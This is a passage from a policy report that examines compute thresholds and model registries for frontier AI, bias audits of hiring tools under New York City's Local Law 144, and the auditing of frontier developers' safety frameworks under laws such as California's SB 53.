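Algorithmic progress further weakens the link between training compute and ability. To check its own estimates, Epoch AI took models whose training compute was known and tried to infer the figure from their test scores. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, under the EU threshold, but scored like a model trained with 1.5 × 10²⁵. DeepSeek-V2 took 10²⁴ and scored like a model trained with more than four times as much. Some of this difference is noise in the method, but a threshold that excluded Qwen-2.5 72B and covered weaker models from 2023 would be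 hard to defend as a measure of ability. Erben and colleagues reply that companies have tended to use efficiency gains to train larger models instead of spending less, so the most capable models should stay above the threshold even as other capable models appear below it.

Distillation is a bigger problem, because the EU's counting rules exclude some of the compute it depends on. A developer distils a model by training a smaller one on its outputs. The Commission counts the compute spent on generating those outputs, if they are private, but not the compute that trained the larger "parent" model. Suppose the developer of the invented model uses it to generate 5 trillion tokens and trains a model with 30 billion parameters on them. Generating the text takes about two operations per parameter per token, or 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and training the small model takes 9 × 10²³. The total is 4.9 × 10²⁴, about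 half the EU threshold. If the parent's training counted, the total would be 4.1 × 10²⁵. The small model may well be weaker than its parent, but it gains abilities that no developer could have produced with 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP alone.

Thresholds also leave out the compute a model uses after training. A model can become more capable at run time if it reasons for longer, or if it makes many attempts and picks the best. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that none of the main threshold schemes attaches duties to this computation. He suggests that an ability needing 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10²⁴ in a model that makes heavy use of run-time computation. This hundredfold gap is illustrative rather than measured. But the problem has already limited Epoch AI's usual method, which it would not apply to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 because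 their scores reflect run-time computation as well as training.

Ansari concludes that training compute no longer determines capability at the frontier. This is fair if "determines" means "fixes by itself". Inferring that training compute no longer matters would go too far, since o1 was probably built on a very large model.

Finally, some models are dangerous because they are specialised. Biological design tools, which predict or generate proteins and genetic sequences, can be small. Epoch AI looked for biology models above 10²⁵ FLOP and found none publicly disclosed. Biden's order dealt with this by setting a threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The July text's definition of a frontier model has no equivalent threshold and covers only models designed for general use, so a specialised pathogen model would fall outside it at any level of compute.

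### A threshold as the start of an inquiry

Defenders of compute thresholds accept most of these points, but reply that crossing a threshold should only lead to closer scrutiny. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, accepts that regulating by capability would be more direct, but argues that governments have to use compute as a proxy until there is a finished model to test.

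EU law follows this logic. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model does not match the most advanced ones and so should not have systemic-risk status. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact equal those of the most advanced models. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists.

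The reply is convincing for models that the threshold catches by mistake, but weaker for dangerous models below the threshold. A developer whose model is wrongly included has a strong incentive to come forward, while one whose model is wrongly left out can stay quiet, so the Commission has to find the model itself. Designation will probably work for a distilled model that millions of people use, but seems much less likely to work for a specialised tool that circulates among a few laboratories.

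### Who files, and when

A register gives the authorities a searchable record of models. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) sets out the fullest design for one. Gillian Hadfield, a co-author, had earlier joined Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly in calling for an American registry. Existing schemes are narrower and serve different purposes.

| Register | What brings a model or system in | When to file | Main contents |
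|---|---|---|---|
| EU notification | Training compute above 10²⁵ FLOP | Within two weeks of knowing the model will cross | Evidence that it meets the threshold, and any argument against systemic-risk status |
| EU high-risk database | A listed use, such as hiring | Before sale | Mainly identity and contact details |
| China's algorithm register | Generating content, or power to influence or mobilise the public | Within 10 days of release | Developer's name, field of use, self-assessment |
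| McKernon and colleagues' proposal | Compute, data, size or a dangerous field | Before public release | Size, compute, data, hardware, security, test results |

The EU requires developers to give notice of a systemic-risk model within two weeks of knowing that it will cross the threshold, which can be well before it does. On 20,000 chips, the invented model would pass 10²⁵ FLOP on the fifteenth day of training, but its developer would have reserved the chips and planned the 50-day run long before. Erben and colleagues think developers typically know one to three weeks before the final run begins. They recommend a first notice when the company commits the chips, a fuller one after training, and a third when the model is final. The first would give the number of chips, the planned duration and the basic design, since the model would not yet have any abilities to report.

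McKernon and colleagues would wait to register models until just before public release, when the information is more reliable and developers have dropped the models they never meant to publish. They admit that a model can do harm earlier, through theft or loss of control during testing. The staged approach looks better, since a short notice before training is almost no burden on a company. Belfield would go further, expanding the early notice over time into a risk assessment and eventually requiring approval before training.

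The hiring tool will go in the EU's other register. The 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk duties, so the tool's developer does not have to register it until December 2027. A tool already on sale by then may never be registered. The Act requires only public bodies to register as deployers, so a private employer that uses the tool files nothing. A rejected applicant could therefore look up the tool in the database, but not find out there whether a particular company had used it.

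China's register, announced in 2021 and extended by further rules in 2022 and 2023, has no compute threshold. McKernon and colleagues describe its main purpose as managing AI's effect on public opinion and preventing social disruption. A company offering the invented model to the Chinese public would have to file because the model generates text, and so would a company offering a model a thousandth of the size. Regulators would have little reason to include a biological design tool that never reached the public in such a register, however dangerous it was.

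### What a national registry would record

Under the proposal by McKernon and colleagues, a model would qualify if it met any of four tests: at least 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, at least 10¹⁴ training tokens, at least 10¹² parameters active at once, or at least 10²³ FLOP combined with training or proven ability in a dangerous field such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. The numbers were examples, set to exclude every model released before 2024. The invented model meets none of the first three tests after its initial training, but enters the register after the extra 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The fourth test improves on a single threshold because it covers small specialised models.

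Developers would describe their security measures, the purpose of the model and how they monitor it after release. They would have to hand over the results of any safety tests they had run, but would not have to run any. McKernon and colleagues leave out licences and mandatory standards because they consider AI safety testing too immature to support them. The registry is meant to give governments the knowledge to write such rules later.

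To limit paperwork, developers could group similar models into families. A new version would need a full entry only if it exceeded the most capable earlier version by some margin (McKernon and colleagues suggest 20%) or came out a set time after the family's first registration. Each new version should be compared with the last one that had a full entry. If it were compared only with its immediate predecessor, four successive versions, each trained with 19% more compute than the last, would double training compute without a full entry.

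The same difficulty over what counts as a separate model has already arisen in Europe, where developers must publish a summary of their training data. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* notes that OpenAI had published a summary for GPT 5.6 Luna but not for GPT 5.6 Sol. If Sol was built from Luna, OpenAI may not have owed a second summary. Without knowing how the two models are related, outsiders cannot tell whether the missing summary is a breach.

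Most of the proposed registry would be secret. Details of a model's design have commercial value, the location of its hardware could attract saboteurs, and test results might show criminals what to try. The public could look up only whether a developer had registered a particular model. This is a reasonable place to start, though it means nobody outside government could spot a false entry. The EU is somewhat more open. The AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models, subject to trade secrets, and most of the database of high-risk systems will be public, except for areas such as policing and migration.

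### Making buyers check

McKernon and colleagues propose fines for failing to register, set as a share of annual turnover. Their main method of enforcement, however, is to make it illegal for others to use a model that should be registered but isn't.

Each registered model would have a public identifier. The hiring tool's vendor would look up the 400-billion-parameter model before building its product on it, and could be fined for using an unregistered model. Vendors would start to demand guarantees of registration in their contracts, and a developer that had not registered would lose its business customers. Pharmacies in the United States must similarly verify that a prescription for a controlled drug comes from a licensed practitioner. McKernon and colleagues would apply the duty to businesses, because prosecuting every member of the public who used an unregistered chatbot would waste public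 money.

Thousands of companies would do checks that a small agency could not. But a buyer who searches the register and finds nothing cannot tell whether the model is illegal or just too small to need registering, because the figures that would settle the question are confidential. The buyer would have to rely on the developer's word, backed by a contract. The method also depends on customers, so it puts no pressure on a company that keeps a model for internal use, and very little on someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it at home.

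### Checking the figures

A developer that wants to avoid a threshold can also understate its training compute, either when it registers or to justify not registering. Erben and colleagues propose that developers report two calculations of compute, one based on the model and one based on the chips, so that officials can compare them. This catches careless errors and clumsy lies, but a careful liar could make the two figures agree. To bring the hypothetical model down to 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, its developer would claim 3.75 trillion training tokens instead of 15 trillion, and 13 days of training instead of 50.

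Erben and colleagues would also investigate models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. In this example, the reported figure is a quarter of the true one. In Epoch AI's tests, compute estimates based on scores could be off by up to a factor of five, so a fourfold understatement might pass for ordinary error or for a clever new training method. Officials can use performance to decide where to look, but they would need other evidence to prove anything. Protected whistleblowers may be the best source of it, because someone inside the company knows how long the chips ran.

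Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to request documents and obtain access to models, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, and a developer that gives inaccurate information can face a fine. The office has said it prefers to begin with informal "technical compliance dialogues". Developers of models released before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, so the office cannot yet enforce the rules on some older models above 10²⁵ FLOP.

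### Cloud providers and hidden training runs

Cloud providers, which rent out chips, are a second source of evidence. Under "know your customer" rules, modelled on those that banks follow to prevent money laundering, they would have to identify anyone who rented more than a certain amount of computing power. They also have records of how many chips a customer used and for how long, so officials could estimate the size of a training run without reading the customer's data. Erben and colleagues caution that the AI Act gives no clear authority to impose such checks, and that cloud providers may resist them to protect their clients' confidentiality.

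Customer checks can miss a large training run if it is split among providers and each sees only its own part. Suppose the invented model's developer rented 5,000 chips from each of four providers. Each would record about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is under the EU threshold, though the whole run is far above it. Training across distant sites is harder than training in one place, but Belfield lists advances in distributed training among the developments that would undermine his scheme. Regulators could detect split runs if providers reported use well below the legal threshold and one authority added up the reports, ideally across borders. This would require collecting data on many customers whose work is of no interest to regulators.

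A developer could also split training over time, by training a model to just under the threshold and passing it to a friendly company to continue. The EU's counting rules cover this case, because a new model's total includes the compute used to produce any parameters it starts from. But in practice the rules depend on the second company admitting where the parameters came from.

The biggest developers own their data centres, which no cloud provider monitors. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators keep a database of large computing clusters and their owners. Such facilities are hard to hide, and few companies can afford them. Belfield would add regular, anonymised reports on chip use and, eventually, inspections. He describes one technique in which an auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to return a solution in time may be busy with an unreported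 training run, but the test does not reveal what it is computing.

Belfield proposes using the supply of chips to get companies to cooperate. A government could refuse to let a company accumulate large numbers of advanced chips unless it took part in the scheme. For a company whose business is training frontier models, this would be a far stronger threat than a fine. It would have little effect on chips already sold, or on a developer who needs only a few hundred chips to distil someone else's model.

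## Auditing AI systems for bias

To learn whether a hiring tool treats women worse than men, a regulator needs a comparison of outcomes for different groups of applicants, because the amount of compute used to train the tool doesn't show this. New York City has required employers to commission such comparisons since July 2023, and researchers and state auditors have examined the results.

### The impact ratio

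Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job through the hiring tool, which passes 50 of the men and 40 of the women on to a recruiter. An auditor first works out each group's selection rate, the share of the group that advances, and then divides each rate by the highest one. The result is the impact ratio:

Men: 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1

Women: 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8

US agencies that enforce employment law assess this number using the four-fifths rule, which dates from 1978. A ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a hiring practice works against a group, whether or not anyone intended it to. The women's ratio is exactly 0.8, so the tool just passes. With one fewer woman, it would be 0.78, and the tool would fail. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the main federal agency in this field, has called the rule "merely a rule of thumb". A low ratio is a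 reason to investigate, not proof of discrimination, which can also occur when the ratio is high.

The ratio does not depend on how many people applied. Even if the tool treated both sexes alike, chance alone would produce a gap of ten points or more about 16% of the time with 200 applicants, but less than once in 100,000 times with 2,000 applicants and the same selection rates. The ratio is 0.8 in both cases, but only the larger sample gives strong evidence of a problem.

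The result also depends on the auditor counting successes rather than failures. If the tool advanced 99% of men and 95% of women, the ratio of women's to men's success rates would be 0.96, close to parity, but the tool would reject women at five times the rate of men.

### Applicants of unknown sex

Many applicants don't state their sex or race. Suppose another 50 people apply for the job without giving their sex. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, show how to work out how much difference they could make. The method assumes that all the unknown applicants belong to one group and calculates the lowest and highest selection rates that group could then have:

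Lowest rate = selected ÷ (applied + unknown)

Highest rate = (selected + unknown) ÷ (applied + unknown)

If all 50 were women and none advanced, the women's rate would be 40/150, or about 0.27. If all 50 advanced, it would be 90/150, or 0.6. Dividing these rates by the men's rate of 0.5 gives an impact ratio between 0.53 and 1.2, so the tool might be failing the four-fifths rule badly or favouring women.

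Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption is unlikely to hold, since the applicants who left the question blank were probably not all women. They also tried a milder assumption, that the unknown applicants divide between the groups in the same proportions as the known ones. For the hiring tool, this counts 25 of the unknown applicants as women. Their results are still unknown, so the women's rate lies between 40/125 and 65/125. If the men's rate stays at 0.5, the ratio lies between 0.64 and 1.04, and the auditor still can't say whether the tool passes.

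The employer knows how many of the 50 advanced, and Gerchick and colleagues recommend publishing that figure because it may narrow the range. Suppose 22 advanced. If all 50 were women, the ratio would now be 0.83. But the 50 are probably a mixture, and if the 22 who advanced were all men and the 28 who didn't were all women, the ratio would be 0.53 again. The extra figure helps only if the auditor also has some idea which of the 50 were men and which were women.

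### Three definitions of fairness

The impact ratio rests on one idea of fairness, that groups should have equal selection rates, but there are others. If an auditor somehow knew which applicants were qualified, meaning that they would do the job well, the auditor could check for equal error rates or for calibration. Error rates are equal when the tool rejects the same share of qualified people and advances the same share of unqualified people in every group. The tool is calibrated when people who get the same result are equally likely to be qualified, whatever their group. Recruiters would care about calibration because without it they would have to interpret the same result differently for men and women.

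These definitions conflict when the groups have different base rates, meaning different shares of qualified people. Suppose 60 of the 100 men and 40 of the 100 women are qualified, perhaps because employers have given women fewer chances to gain experience. The table compares three versions of the tool, with the men's figure first in each pair.

| Version | Number who advance | Women's impact ratio | Qualified people who advance | Unqualified people who advance | Share of those advanced who are qualified |
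|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal error rates | 50 / 40 | 0.8 | 70% / 70% | 20% / 20% | 84% / 70% |
| Calibrated | 80 / 40 | 0.5 | 93% / 70% | 60% / 20% | 70% / 70% |
| Equal selection rates | 50 / 50 | 1.0 | 70% / 75% | 20% / 33% | 84% / 60% |

The version with equal error rates advances 42 qualified and 8 unqualified men, and 28 qualified and 12 unqualified women. A man who advances is more likely to be qualified than a woman who does, because more of the men were qualified to begin with.

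To calibrate the tool, its developer could leave the women's results unchanged and advance 80 men, of whom 56 are qualified. In both groups, 70% of the people advanced and 20% of the people rejected would then be qualified. But an unqualified man would be three times as likely to advance as an unqualified woman.

The version with equal selection rates adds ten women to the first version's selections, chosen at random from those it rejected. On average, two of the ten are qualified. The impact ratio is now 1, but the error rates differ between women and men, as does the share of selected candidates who are qualified.

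Better engineering would not remove the conflict. A group's selection rate is

b × t + (1 − b) × f

where b is the base rate, t the share of qualified people who advance and f the share of unqualified people who advance. If t and f are the same for both groups and b is not, the selection rates must differ, unless t equals f, in which case the tool is no better than a lottery. A perfect tool would have equal error rates and be calibrated as well, but it would advance 60 men and 40 women, a ratio of 0.67, and fail the four-fifths rule. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for tools that give scores: calibration and balanced errors are compatible only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal.

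A legislature that wants a test for bias has to choose which kind of fairness to test for. In hiring, selection rates are the practical choice, because the auditor only has to count how many applicants from each group were selected. Measuring error rates and calibration requires knowing who would have done well in the job. An employer can't observe this for the people it rejected, and its managers' ratings of the people it hired may be biased.

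Equal selection rates would still be a poor absolute requirement. In the example, a perfect tool would fail it. The obvious way to comply would be to set a lower cut-off score for women, but the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids US employers from using different cut-offs on employment tests based on sex or race.

American law deals with this in two steps. A gap in selection rates raises a suspicion, and the employer then has to show that its screening method is relevant to the job. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, treats the second step as the essential one and says the legal test for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires. Using the gap only to raise a suspicion seems sensible, because it is a crude measure. But a bias audit that stops at the impact ratio covers only the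 first step.

### New York City's Local Law 144

Because Colorado repealed its broader duties before they took effect, New York City's law supplies most of the American evidence on compulsory bias audits. The city enacted City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) in December of that year, and enforcement began on 5 July 2023. The law has three main requirements for an employer that uses an automated tool to screen applicants or candidates for promotion:

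- An independent auditor must have audited the tool for bias within the past year.
- The employer must post a summary of the results on its website.
- Applicants must get notice that the employer uses such a tool, and of what it assesses.

The audit must report selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Black women. It does not have to cover age, disability or pregnancy. If a tool gives scores, the auditor reports the share of each group that scored above the median score for the whole sample.

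Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. If the hiring tool's ratio for women were 0.3, the employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool without breaking this law. Other laws against discrimination still apply, and a published ratio of 0.3 would help a plaintiff suing under them. Such a case can cost an employer far more than the fines for ignoring Local Law 144, which *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) puts at a maximum of $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day. An employer with a bad result may therefore be better off ignoring the audit law than complying with it.

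The city hoped that job seekers would use the published figures to avoid biased employers, and that employers would then look for fairer tools. But avoiding employers is hard for someone who needs work. The employer must tell applicants in the notice that they can request a different process, but doesn't have to provide one unless another law, such as disability law, requires it.

Employers also decide for themselves whether the law covers them. Under the city's rules, a tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways. The invented hiring tool seems clearly covered, since nobody reads the low-scoring applications. But another employer could buy the same software, show recruiters every application, and say that the score is one consideration among several. That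 employer would need no audit, and applicants couldn't check how much weight the recruiters really gave the score.

### Missing audits

Compliance appeared low from the start. In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for audits and notices from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined job seeker might. The final count was 18 audit reports and 13 notices, with only 11 employers posting both.

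The evidence doesn't show that about 95% of employers were breaking the law. Of the 391 employers, 124 had no job open in New York City at the time. Among the other 267, the study found 14 audits and 12 notices. An employer with nothing on its website might not use a screening tool, or might have decided that its tool falls outside the definition. It might have sent its notices by email, which the students couldn't see because they didn't apply for any jobs. Or it might have commissioned an audit and not published the results, which would be a breach. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", where an outsider can count the employers that comply but cannot tell which of the others should have. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them.

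The sample consisted largely of companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants.

Suspiciously few of the published impact ratios, nine out of 386, were below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report with low ratios before the students began their search, and the researchers could not establish why. The auditors' remarks are impressions, not measurements, but the auditors see unpublished results, and what they describe fits the incentives the law creates.

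### Inside the published audits

Gerchick and colleagues spent 18 months trying to find every audit. By early November 2024 they had found 116 in 44 reports, because one report can cover several tools or jobs. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue.

In this larger collection, 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. The contrast with the earlier study's nine ratios in 386 is smaller than it appears, because a single low ratio puts a whole audit among the 53%, and the reports in the earlier study had about 30 ratios each. The low ratios all came from comparing racial groups or combinations of race and sex, not from comparing all men with all women. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, the selection rate for a non-white group was less than four-fifths of the rate for a white group. The rest showed no clear pattern.

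The gaps in the data were a bigger problem than the low ratios. In 83% of audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown, and in several, it was unknown for well over half. Gerchick and colleagues applied the method described above to the audits that disclosed how many applicants were unknown. If all of these applicants belonged to the group in question, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. Under the milder assumption, 28% could. Both percentages reflect the worst result each assumption allows, so they don't estimate how many tools discriminate. But a posted ratio of 0.9 is weak evidence that a tool is fair if the employer doesn't know the race of half its applicants.

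Some audits did not examine the tool's behaviour. The law lets an auditor use "test data" when an employer has too few real applicants for a statistically meaningful result, and 16% of the reports did so. In some of these, the auditor had generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores are unrelated to sex or race, so every group will have about the same results if the sample is large enough, however biased the real tool is. Another set of test data gave exactly the same selection rate for every group.

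Other audits often left out Native Americans and Pacific Islanders, because the rules allow an auditor to omit the ratio for a group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The rule has a statistical basis, since a ratio based on six people can swing widely. But it also means that a small group could do badly at every employer in the city without appearing in any audit. Pooling results for such groups across employers might produce large enough numbers, though it would hide which employer was responsible.

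Auditors even differed in how they calculated impact ratios. The law requires them to divide by the highest group's rate, so no ratio can exceed 1, but 54% of audits contained one that did, usually because the auditor had divided by some other group's rate. Many audits also lacked the context readers would need to interpret the numbers. Gerchick and colleagues could not identify the job in 62% of audits, or the date when the employer first used the tool in 86%. Some employers overwrote old audits by publishing new ones at the same web address.

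Companies still advertised their results. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening features were free of any bias, although the public version did not give the number of applicants in each group. The law sets no pass mark, so auditors can set their own. One auditor announced whether each tool had "passed", and Gerchick and colleagues found no published case in which it had declared a failure.

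### Enforcement

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relies mainly on complaints to enforce Local Law 144. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they published their study in 2025.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, called the department's enforcement ineffective. The figures in DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) support this finding. The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also phoned the city's 311 information line with test complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. The department's reviewers had not followed its enforcement workbook or consulted the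 city's technology office.

These failures are largely administrative, and the department agreed to fix most of them. It promised to route complaints properly, train its staff and, where appropriate, ask employers to demonstrate their tools. The demonstrations could matter most, because an inspector has to see a tool in use to judge whether an employer was right to say the law didn't apply. Someone reading the employer's website can check only whether an audit is there and makes sense.

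The department has since gained a more aggressive commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, describes his first ten months. The department has more money and staff and a new research division for data-heavy investigations, and algorithmic decision-making is among its early priorities. WilmerHale advises companies in the city to list their automated hiring tools now. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* also reports that Levine's AI strategy stresses enforcing existing laws. These changes make action under Local Law 144 more likely, but they are not evidence that the department has brought cases against employers. City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

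Strict enforcement would produce more and better audits, but it could not make a bad result unlawful, because the law sets no standard for results. Since January 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). The Illinois act sets a standard but does not require audits that would reveal breaches of it, so the two laws would work better together than either does alone.

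### The federal benchmark

The four-fifths rule may soon lose its official status. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC plans to rescind through a final rule, according to Constangy's *The Big Ten*. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review.

On 8 December 2026 the EEOC also voted to stop requiring tens of thousands of companies to report the make-up of their workforce (Associated Press, *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement*, 2026). New York's audits use the race and sex categories from those reports.

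Neither change would stop the audits. The city's own rules define the impact ratio, and the city can write its own list of categories. The EEOC also cannot repeal the Civil Rights Act's provisions on adverse impact (also called disparate impact), which Burrows regards as one of the few existing ways to hold employers accountable for automated hiring. But auditors, vendors and employers have all treated 0.8 as the passing threshold, and the local law sets none of its own. If the federal government stops recognising 0.8, readers will have even less basis for judging an audit result.

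### Testing language models

Auditors calculate impact ratios from real applicants' results, so the ratios cannot reveal bias until the tool has turned people down. If the vendor built the hiring tool on the 400-billion-parameter model, an auditor could run an experiment before anyone applied. The auditor would copy a set of CVs, changing only the name and choosing names that readers associate with women or men, or with particular racial groups. The tool would score every copy several times, because language models can give different answers to the same question. Any consistent difference in the copies' scores must come from the name.

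Economists first used this method on human recruiters. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent invented CVs to employers in Boston and Chicago. CVs with white-sounding names received about 50% more calls for interview than those with Black-sounding names.

*Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of five language models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. The researchers randomly assigned names signalling sex and race to about 361,000 CVs for entry-level jobs, then had the models score them. The models gave women higher scores than men with similar experience, education and skills, but gave Black men lower scores. The researchers estimated that these differences could change an otherwise similar candidate's chance of being hired by one to three percentage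 points.

A gap of three percentage points is larger in relative terms when the employer is more selective. If 50% of the favoured group and 47% of the other group advance, the impact ratio is 0.94. If the rates are 10% and 7%, the ratio is 0.7, well below the four-fifths threshold.

The experiment avoids two problems with impact ratios. The auditor assigns the names, so no demographic data are missing. Each CV has the same qualifications under every name, so base rates can't differ.

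Its results don't generalize well to other models, however. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested models that rank CVs by how closely they match a job description. White-associated names did better in 85% of their tests, and women's names in only 11%. Both studies found Black men at a disadvantage, but they found opposite effects for sex. The models and tasks were different, and companies have since replaced the models An and colleagues tested. An employer would need a test of the model and instructions it uses, and another each time the vendor changed either.

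Changing names also catches only one kind of bias. Suppose the hiring tool ignores names but rejects everyone with a gap of more than a year in their employment, and advances everyone else. If 30% of the women and 10% of the men have such a gap, 70 of every 100 women and 90 of every 100 men will advance, and the women's ratio will be 0.78. The tool would pass the name test but fail the four-fifths rule. Conversely, if women's CVs were stronger on average, a tool could mark down women's names and still advance equal shares of both sexes. A thorough audit would include both kinds of test. Local Law 144 requires only the ratios, though Gerchick and colleagues list experiments like the name test among the things future laws should consider.

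### From the tool to the job

An audit of hiring software can miss the effects of how an employer uses it, including where the employer sets the cut-off score. New York's measure for scoring tools compares the share of each group that scores above the median, but few employers interview half their applicants. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 52 of the men and 48 of the women score above the median. The ratio of the women's share to the men's is 0.92, which is close to parity. If the employer interviews only the 20 applicants with the highest scores, and 15 are men and 5 are women, the ratio falls to 0.33. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors measure disparities at every point in the range of scores, which would reveal this difference.

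The law allows an auditor to pool data from several employers that use the same tool, which can hide a disparity at one of them. Suppose one employer's settings advance 50 of 100 men and 25 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.5, while four other employers together advance 200 of 400 men and 200 of 400 women. The pooled ratio is 0.9, and all five employers could publish that figure. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of an employer's own data its audit contained.

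The tool is also only one stage in hiring. Software may have determined who saw the job advertisement, and a recruiter will choose among the people the tool lets through. If women face an impact ratio of 0.85 at each of three stages, each stage passes the four-fifths rule, but the ratio for the whole process is about 0.61. Only the employer could calculate that figure, because the tool's vendor never learns who got the job. An audit of the tool also leaves out people who bypass the software through a friend in the company.

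Auditors have often struggled to get the data they wanted. The vendor usually holds the model and its training data, while Local Law 144 places its duties on the employer. The law does not say what access an auditor must have. An auditor who has only the tool's results can show that women do worse, but may be unable to find out that career gaps, for example, are the cause. The employer needs to know the cause to fix the problem.

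Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers register a compliant audit with the enforcing agency before using a tool, and that the agency keep all audits in one public place. For the invented employer, the audit would become a condition of using the tool rather than just a page on a website. Registration would also remove much of the uncertainty that Wright and colleagues encountered, because a listed tool with no audit would be an obvious breach. An employer that denied using such a tool would still not appear on the list, so inspectors would have to visit some of the companies that had filed nothing.

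## Auditing frontier developers for catastrophic and security risks

An auditor has to assess the 400-billion-parameter model's catastrophic risk using evidence from tests of the model, the developer's records and its staff. The auditor can't assess this risk by counting outcomes, as they could with the hiring tool.

These sources can answer three questions. The first, compliance, is whether the developer followed its own safety framework, the document that sets out how it will find and reduce severe dangers. The second, adequacy, is whether following the framework would keep the risk acceptable. The third, evaluation, is what tests show about a particular model's abilities and typical behaviour.

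### Compliant but unsafe

Twelve companies had published a safety framework by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Suppose a developer promises in its framework that staff will ask the model 200 multiple-choice questions about pathogens before each release, and that the safety team will consider extra safeguards if it gets more than 95% right. The model gets 91% right, and the company releases it.

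A compliance auditor would check that staff ran the test, that the model did score 91%, and that the people who approved the release saw the score. The developer would pass. But the framework itself is inadequate. Answering multiple-choice questions is very different from guiding a novice through laboratory work, the framework doesn't explain why the threshold is 95%, and even a perfect score would only have required the safety team to consider acting. An outside tester who gave the same model a search tool and a realistic task might find that it could already help a novice a great deal.

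The opposite can happen too. A developer that promised ten tests and ran nine has broken its word, even if its model is harmless.

A law that punishes developers only for breaking their own commitments gives them a reason to commit to little. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) points to frameworks with phrases such as "we may also solicit external expert input", which no auditor can check because the company complies whatever it does. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades the large developers, finds that their frameworks have become fuller but sometimes lack numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clarity about who makes the decisions. Publishing the frameworks at least lets outsiders identify and criticise such weaknesses.

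A dispute about OpenAI shows that a developer can test its models and still be accused of breaking the law. In May 2026, the company published a framework in which it promised to assess each new model for four kinds of danger and assign it one of three risk tiers for each. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that, according to the watchdog group the Midas Project, OpenAI assigned no tiers in its next three major releases. OpenAI had tested the models and published results under an older framework, and it gave GPT-6 Astra the highest possible danger rating for cyberattacks. But the Midas Project says the older framework includes no assessment of loss of control, one of the four dangers in the new one. OpenAI replies that it is confident it complies with the law, and that the newer document explains how its practices align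 with legal requirements.

The published documents contain no tiers, and outsiders can't tell whether staff assigned them privately or, if not, why. An auditor with access to OpenAI's records could quickly find out, but California, whose law the company is accused of breaking, does not require an audit.

### The California, New York and Illinois laws

California's SB 53 was the first US law to address catastrophic risk from frontier models. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) identifies three main parts: large developers must publish safety frameworks, they must report certain safety incidents, and company whistleblowers get legal protection. Developers must also follow the frameworks they publish.

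Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026) presents this as a bargain in which the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and public bodies get the power to check their claims. The checking is the weaker part of the bargain. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law offers no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement relies on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The OpenAI dispute supports this objection, since it began when a nonprofit read public documents. Ziosi also thinks California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

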